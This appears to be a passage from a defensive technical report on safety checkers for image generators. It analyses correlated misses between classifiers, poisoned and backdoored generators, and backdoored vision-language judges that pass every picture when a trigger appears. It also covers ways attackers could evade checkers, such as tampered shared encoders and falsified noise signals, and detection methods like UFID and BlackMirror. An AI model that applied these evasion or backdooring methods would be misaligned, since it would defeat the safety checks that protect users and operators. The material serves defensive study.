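Every picture in that test was hateful, so a checker that flagged everything would have scored 100%. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) added illusions that hide harmless digits. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful pictures flagged and the share of harmless ones passed. With fixed alterations such as blurring, balanced accuracy reached at most about 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. These tests used simple rules on top of CLIP rather than GPT-4o, but they suggest part of the earlier improvement came from flagging any picture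 with a hidden shape.

Their own method combines several views of the picture:

1. The program makes seven versions of each picture. One is the original, and the others bring out contrast, edges, large shapes, or the separation between figure and background.
2. It does the same with a stored picture of each known hateful message.
3. CLIP turns all the versions into vectors, and the program compares matching versions, blurred with blurred and edges with edges.
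4. A small network decides how much weight to give each version for this particular picture. It relies more on the blurred version when the message is faint.
5. The program names the closest stored message, and another small network decides whether the picture is harmful.

This reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2% on messages held out of the training data. It passed 90.6% of the harmless digit illusions, which implies that it caught about 96% of the hateful pictures. The same system trained only on the original view reached 79.5%. CLIP stayed unchanged, so it could recognise the messages when given suitable versions of the picture.

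The method would still wrongly flag about 9% of harmless illusions. Chen and Soydaner didn't include ordinary pictures in this test, so it's unclear how many false alarms a normal service would get. To identify a message, the program needs a stored example of it, although an operator can add new ones without retraining. The method also counters only one trick, and blurring a painted nude, for example, won't make it easier to recognise. An attacker who knows which alterations a service uses can also include them in the rehearsal.

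### Retraining the checker

Operators can also train a checker to recognise pictures it has missed. *Hate in Plain Sight* trained a version of CLIP on its hateful illusions and a similar number of harmless ones. This model caught 94.7% of the hateful illusions in the test set, and 93.1% of the pictures it flagged were hateful. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the model may do less well on illusions made in another way.

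Wu and colleagues suggest a similar approach for memes: training a classifier on known hateful memes, comparing generated pictures with descriptions of those memes, and updating the classifier and descriptions as new memes appear. They also suggest that when users report a harmful result, the owner fine-tune the generator on the reported prompt paired with clean pictures. They expect these measures to work but didn't test them.

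The researchers did test fine-tuning on unrelated material, which a service might do to adapt a model. After they trained a poisoned model on ten pictures of a cartoon racing car, it drew the car correctly, but the images it produced for cat prompts still had a similarity of more than 0.75 to the Happy Merchant. To repair the model, its owner needs to know which prompt is affected, and usually learns this only after someone has seen the result.

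The value of retraining therefore depends heavily on how quickly the operator learns of the problem. For example, a service might receive 100 targeted prompts a day, with a = 0.9 and a checker that misses everything the attacker chose. If it takes 30 days to get a useful report and update the checker, 2,700 harmful pictures reach users, compared with 270 if it takes three days. An updated checker that catches 90% of the pictures would still let through nine a day.

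Users are likely to complain when an innocent prompt produces a shocking picture, so this reply is fairly strong for gore or pornography. It is weaker for a meme whose meaning many users don't know. It may not work at all for a red tie or a logo, because nobody who receives the picture has anything to report.

### Adding more checkers

A service can run several checkers and block a picture if any of them flags it. If two checkers each pass 5% of an attacker's candidate pictures and their misses are unrelated, one candidate in 400 passes both. The attacker then gets two or three usable pictures from 1,000 candidates, compared with 50 against a single checker.

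That slows rehearsal, but generating candidates takes little compute, so an attacker who has copies of both checkers can produce more until enough pass. With a = 0.9, the service would deliver the harmful image on up to 90% of targeted prompts, even with two checkers.

A checker that the attacker can't query changes the result much more. Suppose the service runs one public checker, which the attacker has learned to evade completely, and one private checker that catches 90% of the same pictures. The harmful image then reaches users on about 9% of targeted prompts. The private checker could be somewhat worse than the public one on standard tests and still block more of these pictures, because the attacker couldn't select ones that it misses. A small operator might get such a checker by fine-tuning an open model on its own examples and not publishing the result.

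The hateful illusions show that adding more checkers may not be enough. The six dedicated classifiers in that study came from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and two open projects. Their separate detection rates for symbols that people noticed at once add up to 34%, so all six together could have caught at most about a third of those pictures, even if no two classifiers had flagged the same one. Another checker helps only if it catches pictures the others miss, and checkers built from the same parts may miss many of the same ones.

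## Shared parts, shared suppliers and correlated misses

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of harmful images, and a service blocks any image that either flags. Only 4% of harmful images get through if the checkers' misses are unrelated, but 20% still do if both miss exactly the same images. Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by running several programs that did the same job.

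### The mathematics of redundancy

Engineers building redundant software gave one specification to separate teams and expected them to make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that separate work doesn't guarantee independent failures, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

Their model uses a function θ(x). Out of all the programs that people might write for a task, θ(x) is the share that would fail on input x. For output checkers, it can stand for the share of comparable checkers that miss harmful image x. If an operator picks two of these checkers at random, both miss image x with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all harmful images gives

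chance that both miss = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ], the average of θ, is the miss rate of a typical checker. Its square is the share of images that two such checkers would both miss if their misses were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies from image to image. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically every image is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and chance decides which condition applies to both. Neither coin affects the other, and each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time rather than 25%.

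The gap widens when the difficulty varies more. Suppose 80% of harmful images are easy, with θ = 0.05, and 20% are hard, with θ = 0.8:

one checker misses: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.20

both miss: 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.13

The variance, 0.09, is the difference between 13% and the 4% that independence would give. An attacker who uses only the hard images gets 0.8², or 64%, of them past both checkers. With a = 0.9, about 58% of targeted prompts deliver a harmful image. An operator who multiplied the two miss rates would expect 3.6%.

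Adding more checkers of the same kind reduces misses slowly. Three together would miss about 10% of all harmful images and 51% of the hard ones. If their misses were independent, they would miss 0.8% of all harmful images. Ten checkers would still miss about 11% of the hard images.

Eckhardt and Lee worked out a similar case for programs that decide by majority vote. They assumed that a typical program fails on two inputs in 10,000. Almost no data existed on how difficulty varies between inputs, so they invented a spread they considered reasonable. Under these assumptions, getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, whereas five would have been enough if the programs failed independently.

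The model assumes that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, which isn't true when an attacker picks hard images. It also describes the average over many possible pairs of programs. A particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs, and so do better together than they would if their failures were independent. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect correlated misses in image checkers, but only testing a given pair can show how correlated its misses are.

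### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of the independence assumption. Some organisations already relied on the assumption at the time. Swedish State Railways, for example, ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and switched the signals to red if their results differed. An image service that blocks a picture when either of its checkers flags it works on the same principle.

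Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Before the experiment began, each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more tests and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

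The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. The paper's statistics imply that independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Common teachers don't explain the overlap, because programs from different universities also failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 tests in total, so we would expect less than one shared failure by chance.

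Many of the shared mistakes came from the problem itself. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a programmer can measure the angle they form. More than one programmer remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37 of the same tests. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but produces errors when a computer rounds the numbers. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

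Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other applications. The programs were short, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. The tenfold excess of joint failures therefore can't be used to estimate how often two image checkers fail together. But the students shared only the problem and some of their training, while image checkers often share components, training pictures and labels.

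### A shared encoder

Of the five conventional classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested, four use CLIP and the fifth, NudeNet, uses Xception. The vision-language model LLaVA also uses CLIP to encode images. An operator who runs the Stable Diffusion checker for nudity and Q16 for violence, then adds the more modern LLaVA as a second opinion, has three checkers that depend on the same kind of encoder.

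Sharing an encoder saves money because CLIP accounts for most of the computation, and a service can run it once and pass the vector to several small classifiers. But if a harmful symbol barely changes the vector, θ will be high for the whole group of classifiers.

It is hard to establish how much this raises the number of shared misses. Qu and colleagues report that Q16 and GPT-4V both labelled 58 hateful images as safe, but that count doesn't fit the paper's other figures. GPT-4V missed only about 23 of the 160 hateful pictures in the hate category, so the two classifiers can't have shared more than about 23 misses there. The 58 may include hateful content in pictures from other categories. If the classifiers' misses were independent, both would miss about seven of the 160. The published figures don't show whether the true number is closer to seven or to 23. Even an exact count wouldn't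 isolate the effect of CLIP, because GPT-4V's encoder isn't public.

The same study also suggests that checkers can share weaknesses without sharing an encoder. Qu and colleagues collected the sexual images that the Stable Diffusion checker, LAION's detector or NudeNet had wrongly passed, and grouped them by similarity. Among the generated images, nudes in artistic styles and grids of small pictures stood out. NudeNet has these weaknesses even though it doesn't contain CLIP. A likely reason is that it learned from real-world pictures, as LAION's detector did. The researchers pooled the three classifiers' mistakes before grouping them, so the groups don't show how many pictures all three missed.

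A large number of shared misses doesn't prove that checkers are correlated either. Researchers tried six dedicated classifiers on hateful illusions, and at least two thirds of the symbols that people noticed immediately got past all six. But each classifier caught so few that six independent ones with the same detection rates would together have missed about as many.

A researcher could isolate CLIP's contribution by training several checkers on the same pictures, some with CLIP and some with other encoders, and comparing which images each one misses. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

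Avoiding CLIP can also make a checker easier to fool. Qu and colleagues tested classifiers on pictures with added noise, computed in a single step to mislead each one. The four classifiers that use CLIP remained correct on 31% to 71% of pictures, while NudeNet, which doesn't use it, remained correct on only 8% to 11%. They attribute the difference to CLIP's training on 400 million captioned images, which NudeNet lacks. A different encoder is therefore more useful if it was trained as broadly.

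### How independent the checker is of the generator

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, used the Stable Diffusion safety checker to compare three versions of the generator. They say the checker works independently of the generators because it was not involved in training them, and argue that this makes the evaluation objective.

The claim is correct in a sense that matters for poisoning. The checker has its own weights, so neither an attacker who alters the generator's weights nor a new version of the generator changes the checker.

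But Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its checker use two halves of the same CLIP model. The generator reads prompts with the text half, and the checker examines pictures with the image half. OpenAI trained the two halves together, so they may have learned some of the same mistaken associations. Briglia and colleagues note that newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, also use CLIP, alongside a second text encoder called T5.

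Sharing CLIP between the generator and a checker probably matters less for a poisoned generator than for accidents. In the attack that turned cats into hateful memes, the generator drew the meme because the attacker had trained it to, not because of an error in CLIP. The checker's own image encoder and stored concepts determined whether it detected the meme. For a service worried about poisoning, a component shared by two checkers is therefore a bigger concern than CLIP's presence in both the generator and one checker.

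The situation is different if the attacker tampers with CLIP itself. Briglia and colleagues mention earlier attacks that did this with poisoned training data or manipulated embeddings. If an attacker alters only the generator's text encoder, as in Rickrolling the Artist, the checker's image encoder still works. A tampered image encoder could do more damage. Suppose it gave every picture with a small mark in one corner the vector of a harmless landscape. Every checker that loaded this copy would pass the marked pictures, whatever concepts it stored, and a compromised generator could learn to draw the mark. θ for these pictures would be 1 across the group, so ten checkers would catch no more of them than one would.

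This attack works only if the attacker gets the tampered encoder into the operator's checkers. An operator who downloads each checker with its own encoder from the original publisher is much harder to attack than one who runs several classifiers on a copy of CLIP that came with a stranger's generator.

### What a data filter leaves behind

Developers also use image classifiers to clean training data. LAION, for instance, scores the pictures in its datasets with its own CLIP-based detector. If the training-data filter and the output checker have similar weaknesses, the unsafe pictures that remain after filtering will be ones the checker is bad at recognising.

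The earlier example shows how strong this effect could be. In it, a training set contains 1,000 explicit pictures, 800 easy to recognise and 200 hard. The filter misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, which leaves 40 easy and 160 hard. Filtering therefore raises the share of hard pictures in the explicit material from 20% to 80%. If the generator's explicit output has the same mix as the remaining pictures, an output checker with the same weaknesses as the filter will miss 65% of it, compared with 20% for the original mix.

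A real generator won't reproduce the mix exactly, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 shows a pattern of this kind. Its developers filtered adult content out of the LAION data they trained it on. Wu, Shen and colleagues found that it generated fewer sexual images than version 1.5 but still produced nudes for some art-related prompts, including one that named Miles Johnston, an artist known for surreal pencil drawings. Nudes in artistic styles are also among the pictures that LAION's detector and the Stable Diffusion checker often miss. This is only suggestive, since nobody has traced the generated nudes back to pictures that the filter let through.

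The same problem affects measurements of progress. Wu, Shen and colleagues gave each generator 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images and made ten pictures per prompt. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged an average of 20.9% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from Stable Diffusion XL. In the invented example, the checker's detection rate falls from 80% to 35% after filtering, so it would flag less than half as many pictures even if the generator produced as many explicit images as before.

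This effect probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Two of the researchers looked at pictures from the three versions and saw fewer exposed bodies in the later ones. But they chose prompts where the checker's scores had fallen, so they were unlikely to find prompts where unsafe images had merely become harder for the checker to detect.

A poisoner who can only contribute training data has to get pictures past the training-data filter. If the output checker is similar to that filter, pictures that pass the filter will often produce output that passes the checker. The filter still helps by excluding blatant pictures, but the two together protect the service less than two independent barriers would. A poisoner who fine-tunes the finished generator avoids the filter. Developers could reduce the overlap by filtering the training data with one kind of classifier and checking the output with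 another.

### One supplier for both models

Even an honest supplier can build the same mistakes into a generator and its checker by using the same training pictures or the same narrow definition of harm for both. Models from different organisations can also share origins. Qu and colleagues report that LLaVA and InstructBLIP were both trained on a set of instructions generated by GPT-4V, and that the versions they tested both contain the language model Vicuna. Verdicts from LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V are therefore not independent of one another.

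A malicious supplier could deliberately compromise both models. Briglia and colleagues tested backdoors in each kind of model, though not together. On captions of everyday scenes, their trigger increased nudity and also raised the share of violent pictures from almost nothing to 27% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 52% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 91% for FLUX. The effect depended on the prompt. On 463 former jailbreak prompts with the unsafe content removed, even Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced nudity 68% of the time and violence 79% of the time.

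In a separate experiment, the researchers put a similar backdoor into LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, two vision-language models that an operator could use as checkers. They showed the models 9,000 harmful pictures from one collection and 10,631 from another, and asked whether each was harmful. When the question contained the trigger, both models answered "no" for every picture. Without the trigger, they recognised harmful pictures as well as the unaltered models did, so an operator's ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor.

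If one trigger activated both backdoors, the checker would fail exactly when the generator produced harmful images. With a = 0.9 and a checker that normally detects 95% of the harm, the share of targeted prompts that yield a harmful image would rise from 4.5% to 90%. That figure is a projection, because the researchers never ran a compromised generator and a compromised judge as one pipeline. They tested the judges on pictures from existing collections, with the word "image" as the trigger, whereas the generators' trigger was a Cyrillic letter.

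This trigger would be hard to use against a real checker, because an operator normally asks the same fixed question about every picture. If that question contains the trigger, the checker passes everything, which the operator should notice at the first test; otherwise the backdoor stays inactive. The attack is better suited to a checker that also reads the user's prompt, as some guard models can, because a trigger in the prompt would reach both the generator and the checker.

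An operator can block that route by giving the checker only the picture and a fixed question. When the generator is compromised, withholding the prompt loses little useful information, since the victim's prompt is innocent. But the picture could still contain a trigger. Briglia and colleagues cite earlier attacks on models that answer questions about pictures, which combined a trigger in the text with one in the image.

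Reviewing the supplier's code is unlikely to be enough. Just one of the 14 practitioners in Briglia and colleagues' study found a backdoor, and only after a warning. The backdoor code made up 1% to 1.5% of each file, and several participants suspected harmless code instead.

The proposed audit, which checks for abnormal changes between a model's layers, did better and flagged more than 90% of triggered prompts. It could also identify the word responsible, which would help an operator who doesn't know the trigger. For Qwen3-VL, it identified the trigger in 499 of 500 cases, and removing that word cleared the alert in 491. For the image-search model BLIP, it identified the trigger in 94% of cases, and removing it cleared 87.8% of the alerts.

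But these tests covered a backdoor that made Qwen3-VL refuse innocent questions and one that skewed BLIP's search results. The audit hasn't been tried on models that judge harm or generate images. Briglia and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could make the change less noticeable by spreading it over several layers.

False alarms would be a practical difficulty, since the audit wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean prompts for Qwen3-VL. If a service received a million prompts a day and 100 contained the trigger, staff would face about 26,000 false alerts along with the 100 real ones. They could look for words that recurred in the alerts, though this would work less well for a rare trigger.

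### Detectors that read the generator's signals

Some detectors act before the picture is finished. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses the noise a diffusion model predicts at step 5 of 50. A small neural network checks whether this noise resembles the noise from unsafe prompts. If it does, the detector stops the generation, which keeps the picture from the user and saves computing time.

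The network learned from 1,400 unsafe prompts in seven categories and 1,400 ordinary captions. In tests with equal numbers of unsafe and harmless prompts, it classified 91% correctly when the unsafe prompts were plainly worded and 94% when attackers had disguised them. It missed about one in ten of the plainly worded unsafe prompts. Catching 95% of them would have meant also blocking 26% of the harmless prompts.

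Yang and colleagues compared their method only with seven detectors that work from the prompt, so the results don't show whether reading the noise is better than checking the finished picture. The harmless examples all came from captions of everyday photographs, so the network may have learned to recognise the style of those captions as well as the absence of harm. If so, it would do worse on harmless prompts about art.

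The method is attractive to a service worried about poisoning because it checks the noise, which depends on what the generator is about to draw. A prompt filter checks only the text, such as "a photo of a cat". Yang and colleagues found that disguised prompts produced much the same noise as plain ones because both led to similar pictures. By the same reasoning, an innocent prompt that activates a backdoor might produce noise that reveals the harmful picture.

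The tests covered only untampered versions of Stable Diffusion, but an attacker who controls the generator also controls the noise the detector reads. The attacker could train the generator to predict ordinary-looking noise at step 5 and add the harmful content later. This would be difficult if that content changed the whole picture, because early steps largely settle the layout, but easier for a small hate symbol. Reading the noise at several steps would make the attack harder. Tampered code could also give the detector false readings. Even legitimate fine-tuning changes the noise, so the detector might need retraining for each version of the generator.

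An output checker has the advantage of examining the pixels that the user will see. An attacker can falsify a generator's internal signals without changing the picture, but the picture has to look harmful to harm its viewer. A compromised generator could still add faint noise that misleads a known checker. Detection during generation is most useful as an extra safeguard on a generator the operator has good reason to trust. Neither it nor an audit of the model's internal layers should replace a separate output checker.

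### What real diversity would take

Knight and Leveson concluded that relying on chance to produce different programs may not be effective. They contrast this with hardware engineering, where designers look for ways several components could fail together and change the design to make such failures less likely. An operator could likewise choose a second checker by starting with the images the first one misses.

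The table continues the earlier example, in which the first checker misses 5% of easy images and 80% of hard ones. It assumes that the checkers' misses are unrelated within each group.

| Second checker | Misses alone | Both miss, all images | Both miss, images hard for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weaknesses as the first | 20% | 13% | 64% |
| Misses 20% of every kind | 20% | 4% | 16% |
| Misses 30% of every kind | 30% | 6% | 24% |
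| Has a different 20% of images that it finds hard | 20% | 1.75% | 4% |

A second checker that misses 30% of harmful images can thus be far more useful than one that misses 20%. In the last row, the pair misses fewer harmful images than it would if the checkers' misses were independent, because images that are hard for one checker are easy for the other. The attacker gains little by switching to images that are hard for the second checker, since the first catches nearly all of those.

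Checkers from different companies can still miss the same images, because both companies may build on CLIP or train on the same public pictures. An operator could pair a classifier that judges the whole picture with one that searches for exposed body parts or reads any text in the image. The two would also need different training pictures and labels, since NudeNet has its own encoder and still misses painted nudes. To protect against a malicious supplier, the operator would also need to download the generator and the checkers separately and run them as separate programs, so that someone who compromises the generator doesn't also control a checker.

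Checkers that start out different can become more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers the debugging of several versions of a program, which makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Something similar could happen if the makers of two checkers retrain them on the same benchmark. Both would detect more of its images, but the images they still missed might overlap more.

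Measuring how many misses two checkers share requires running both on the same harmful images and recording which ones each misses. Separate miss rates don't determine the overlap, because two checkers that each miss 200 of 1,000 images could share anywhere from none to all 200. If their misses were independent, the expected overlap would be 40. In the example with two similar checkers, it is 130.

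The operator should also count shared misses separately for each kind of image. In that example, 128 of the 130 shared misses would come from the 200 hard images, so the joint miss rate would be 13% overall but 64% on the images that matter to an attacker. Rates for small categories are uncertain. If two checkers share no misses on 100 hateful images, their true joint miss rate could still be about 3%, and a test with ten images would reveal very little.

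Combining diverse checkers also causes more false alarms than combining similar ones. If two checkers each wrongly block 4% of harmless pictures, using both blocks 4% when they make the same mistakes and almost 8% when their mistakes are unrelated. An operator who judges a new checker mainly by how many extra complaints it causes will therefore tend to prefer one that resembles the checker already in use.

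## What blocking an image achieves, and what the blocks reveal

When a checker flags an image, the user usually gets a black picture or an error message. Many people will then try again. Early Stable Diffusion code included a suggestion to retry with a different prompt or random seed.

### Trying again

Each new attempt gives the checker another chance to miss. If the checker misses a share m of harmful images and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k harmful images gets through is

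1 − (1 − m)^k

If a checker misses 5% of harmful images and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one harmful image gets through is 18.5% in four attempts and 40% in ten. A service that shows four pictures per prompt reaches 18.5% on the first request.

A person who wants a picture of a cat will probably keep trying until a picture appears. With a = 0.9 and a 5% miss rate, each attempt has a 4.5% chance of showing a harmful picture, a 10% chance of showing a harmless one and an 85.5% chance of being blocked. The picture that finally appears will therefore be harmful 31% of the time (4.5 out of 14.5). If the service refuses further attempts after three blocks, the chance of seeing a harmful picture falls to about 12%, but 63% of users never get a picture.

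Attempts often aren't independent. A generator run with the same prompt, settings and random seed normally produces the same image, so the checker gives the same result. Similarly, if a backdoor always produces one fixed image, the checker will either block it every time or pass it every time.

Miss rates can also differ between prompts. Suppose a checker catches every harmful image for nine out of ten targeted prompts and misses half for the tenth. Its average miss rate is still 5%, but the average chance of a leak in four attempts is 9.4%, compared with 18.5% if every prompt had a 5% miss rate. Uneven misses make repeated attempts less dangerous on average, although they also make a second checker less useful. In this example, all the risk comes from the tenth prompt, which has a 94% chance of leaking a harmful image in four attempts.

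Jailbreakers repeat their attempts deliberately. In tests for Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), the chatbot Grok repeatedly refused to generate images from a jailbreak prompt. Mindgard, the British security company that had demonstrated the prompt, said repeated attempts can eventually succeed. The victim of a poisoned generator may make as many attempts without knowing there is anything to avoid.

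### When the block does the damage

A poisoner can cause a denial of service, an attack that makes a service unusable, by making an ordinary prompt produce pornography so blatant that the checker blocks it. This is easier than getting a harmful picture past the checker, and a better checker makes it more effective. With a = 0.9 and perfect detection, the checker blocks the output of 90% of requests for the targeted subject.

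The attacker could choose a competitor's product, a politician's name or a religious object. A user who asks for a photo of a kippah and gets a content warning may conclude that the service treats a Jewish symbol as obscene. The operator also pays to generate pictures that nobody sees. In the earlier example with a 5% miss rate, a user needs about seven attempts, on average, to get one picture.

Blocking the prompt as well as the image can stop people from making ordinary requests. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, reported that Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about the company's Copilot Designer. Jones said the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman. Microsoft began blocking some terms that had produced offensive pictures, including "pro-choice" and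 "pro-life", according to GZERO Media. Nothing suggests that anyone had poisoned that generator, but if someone had, blocking the targeted words would have completed the denial of service.

Blocking an image doesn't repair the generator, so the harmful pictures will reach users if the operator later loosens the checker's threshold or moves the generator to a service without a checker. The affected prompt won't work normally again until the operator repairs or replaces the generator.

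### Flags as an alarm

A checker's flags can help an operator notice that a generator needs replacing. Suppose a checker normally flags 0.5% of images from innocent prompts, about the rate in an earlier test with harmless captions. Then 200 images generated from the prompt "a photo of a cat" should produce about one flag. Forty flags would be alarming, because chance would almost never produce so many.

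Far fewer than forty flags would justify a closer look. By chance, about one prompt in 280 would produce five or more flags in 200 images. An operator who monitored 10,000 prompts would get about 35 false alarms with a threshold of five flags, but probably none with a threshold of eight.

Some innocent prompts are normally flagged much more often than others, as the Stable Diffusion checker's false alarms on pictures of Donald Trump showed. Before blaming a generator, an operator can run the same prompt through one from a trusted source and apply the same checker. If the checker flags many images from both, the cause is probably the prompt or the checker.

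The overall flag rate won't reveal a rare trigger. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, it can add at most 0.001 percentage points, even if the checker flags every resulting image. A service with a million requests a day would normally have about 5,000 flags, give or take about 70 by chance, and the trigger would add at most ten.

The operator needs to count flags for each prompt and for each word and short phrase, since a trigger can appear in many prompts. The records have to preserve the exact characters. If the logging program changes a Cyrillic "о" into a Latin one, the operator can't tell triggered requests from ordinary ones. The operator can keep these counts without recording who typed each prompt, although the prompts themselves may contain private details.

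Some triggers will be too rare for even these counts to help. The operator can then rerun each flagged prompt 20 times without showing anyone the results. At the normal rate, only about one prompt in 220 would have two or more of its 20 images flagged. A prompt that contains a trigger would have about 17 flagged, assuming a = 0.9 and 95% detection. Because only 0.5% of requests produce a flag, the reruns would add about 10% to the number of images the service generates.

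Even a poor checker can give useful warning of an attack. A checker that detects only 5% of the attacker's images does almost nothing to contain them, but with a = 0.9, it still flags about nine of 200 images from the targeted prompt instead of one. If those images came from live requests, about 171 harmful images would already have reached users. An operator who ran the same test before launch would get the warning without exposing anyone.

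A confirmed alarm also tells the operator which prompt to repair.

If the attacker chooses a type of harmful image that the checker always passes, the checker won't flag any of the attacker's images. The targeted prompt might even be flagged less often than before the attack, because those images have replaced ones that sometimes caused false alarms. A low flag rate is therefore poor evidence that a generator is clean.

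### Comparing the picture with the prompt

If a generator responds to "a photo of a cat" with a cartoon frog, someone can notice the mismatch without knowing that the frog is a hate symbol. An operator can look for such mismatches without seeing the generator's internals or knowing which harms to expect.

The simplest method uses CLIP to measure the similarity between the prompt and the picture. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. When a backdoor replaced the whole picture with a fixed image, the average similarity fell from 0.292 to 0.198. When another turned dogs into cats, it fell only from 0.321 to 0.305, because the rest of the scene still matched the prompt.

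*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead checks whether the pictures change too little when the prompt changes. It adds random phrases such as "Iron Man" to the user's prompt, generates a picture for each version, and measures how similar the pictures are. Pictures from an ordinary prompt vary, but a triggered backdoor often keeps producing the attacker's subject. In tests on text-to-image generators, UFID scored a randomly chosen triggered prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 89% of the time. It works less well when the attacker's pictures are themselves varied.

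The BlackMirror method combines the two ideas:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt.
2. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture several times, and the program keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists.
3. The program notes any requested objects that are missing and any unrequested ones that are present.
4. It randomly removes correctly drawn objects from the prompt, to vary the scene while keeping the trigger, and generates five more pictures.
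5. The vision-language model checks whether each mismatch recurs. If one does so in practically every picture, the program reports a backdoor.

For example, a prompt with a hidden trigger might ask for a dog on a bed but produce a picture of a cat on a bed with a tree outside. If the cat appears in all five new pictures and the tree doesn't, the cat is the better evidence of a backdoor. The program also checks for unrequested styles and small inserted images.

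Li and colleagues tested eight backdoors with about 200 prompts each, half of them containing the trigger.

| Method | Triggered prompts detected | Clean prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 71.9% | 42.5% |
| UFID | 79.6% | 48.8% |
| BlackMirror | 95.4% | 15.1% |

Without the last two steps, BlackMirror wrongly flagged 93% of clean prompts because of unrequested details like the tree.

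The eight backdoors did things like replace cats with zebras or turn pictures black and white, and none was designed to produce sexual or hateful pictures. A backdoor that turned a cat into pornography might be easier to detect, since it would change almost everything in the picture. The kippah example could be harder to detect, because if the antisemitic caricature shows a man wearing a kippah, the requested object is present, and untampered generators often include a man too.

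An attacker could also evade the method by making the backdoor less consistent. The default threshold requires a mismatch in all five new pictures. If each picture has a 90% chance of containing the attacker's subject, all five will contain it only 59% of the time. A subtle political or social slant that appears in 65% of pictures will appear in all five only 12% of the time. An operator can lower the threshold, but this causes more false alarms.

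False alarms make BlackMirror impractical for checking every request. If ten requests in a million contained the trigger, it would find nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 150,000 others. It would also need to generate six pictures per request instead of one. It is better suited to following up complaints, or to testing a downloaded generator on prompts that an attacker might target.

### What hosted services do with flags

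OpenAI has published figures on output blocking for several of its image generators. They come from tests with prompts meant to produce prohibited images, so they don't show how often ordinary users encounter such images.

In tests reported in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), blocking at the prompt and output stages prevented violations in 95.5% of cases. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well raised this to 97.1%, but the share of acceptable requests that the system fulfilled fell from 94.1% to 85.6%.

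OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives separate results for the output checker. An automated grader judged which images violated the company's rules, and OpenAI counted how many each safeguard would have caught. In thinking mode, the system reasons and uses tools before producing an image.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that violated the rules | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
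| Caught by the output checker | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt checker | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |

When a generator is compromised and the prompt is innocent, only the output checker's figures are relevant. With a = 0.9 and the same detection rates, a harmful image would reach the user on about 11% of targeted prompts in instant mode and 21% in thinking mode. The 21% figure may be too high for blatant images, because OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, and the violations that remained may have been unusually hard to recognise.

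These results also give a rare measurement of how often the two safeguards miss the same images. In instant mode, both missed the same 27 images, compared with about 20 if their misses had been independent. In thinking mode, both missed the same 58, close to the 56 expected by chance. Neither count includes images that the grader also failed to recognise.

For the main version of Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that 1.09% of the test prompts ended with an unsafe picture that the safeguards would have let through. For hate, the rate was only 0.36%, in large part because about 88% of the prompts produced a safe picture. The safeguards blocked about 12%. For sexual content, only 10% of the prompts produced a safe picture, and the safeguards blocked 89%. A poisoned generator wouldn't produce safe pictures as reliably as Images 2.5 did for hate, so the 0.36% is a poor guide to how much of its hateful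 output would reach users.

OpenAI withholds pictures that violate its policies. For suspected biological misuse, it also uses automated systems and human reviewers, and sometimes suspends accounts for continued misuse. This approach is reasonable when the user is the adversary, but a service that applied it to sexual or hateful images from a poisoned generator could suspend the victims, especially those who kept trying.

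Comparing flags across accounts would help show whether the generator or the user is causing them. The generator is the more likely cause when many unrelated people get flags for the same innocent prompt, and the user is more likely when one person gets flags for many carefully worded prompts. OpenAI doesn't describe a search for tampered generators in either of the 2026 cards, though it may do one privately. It trains its own generators, so it has less reason to worry about tampering than a small company that downloads one from a stranger.

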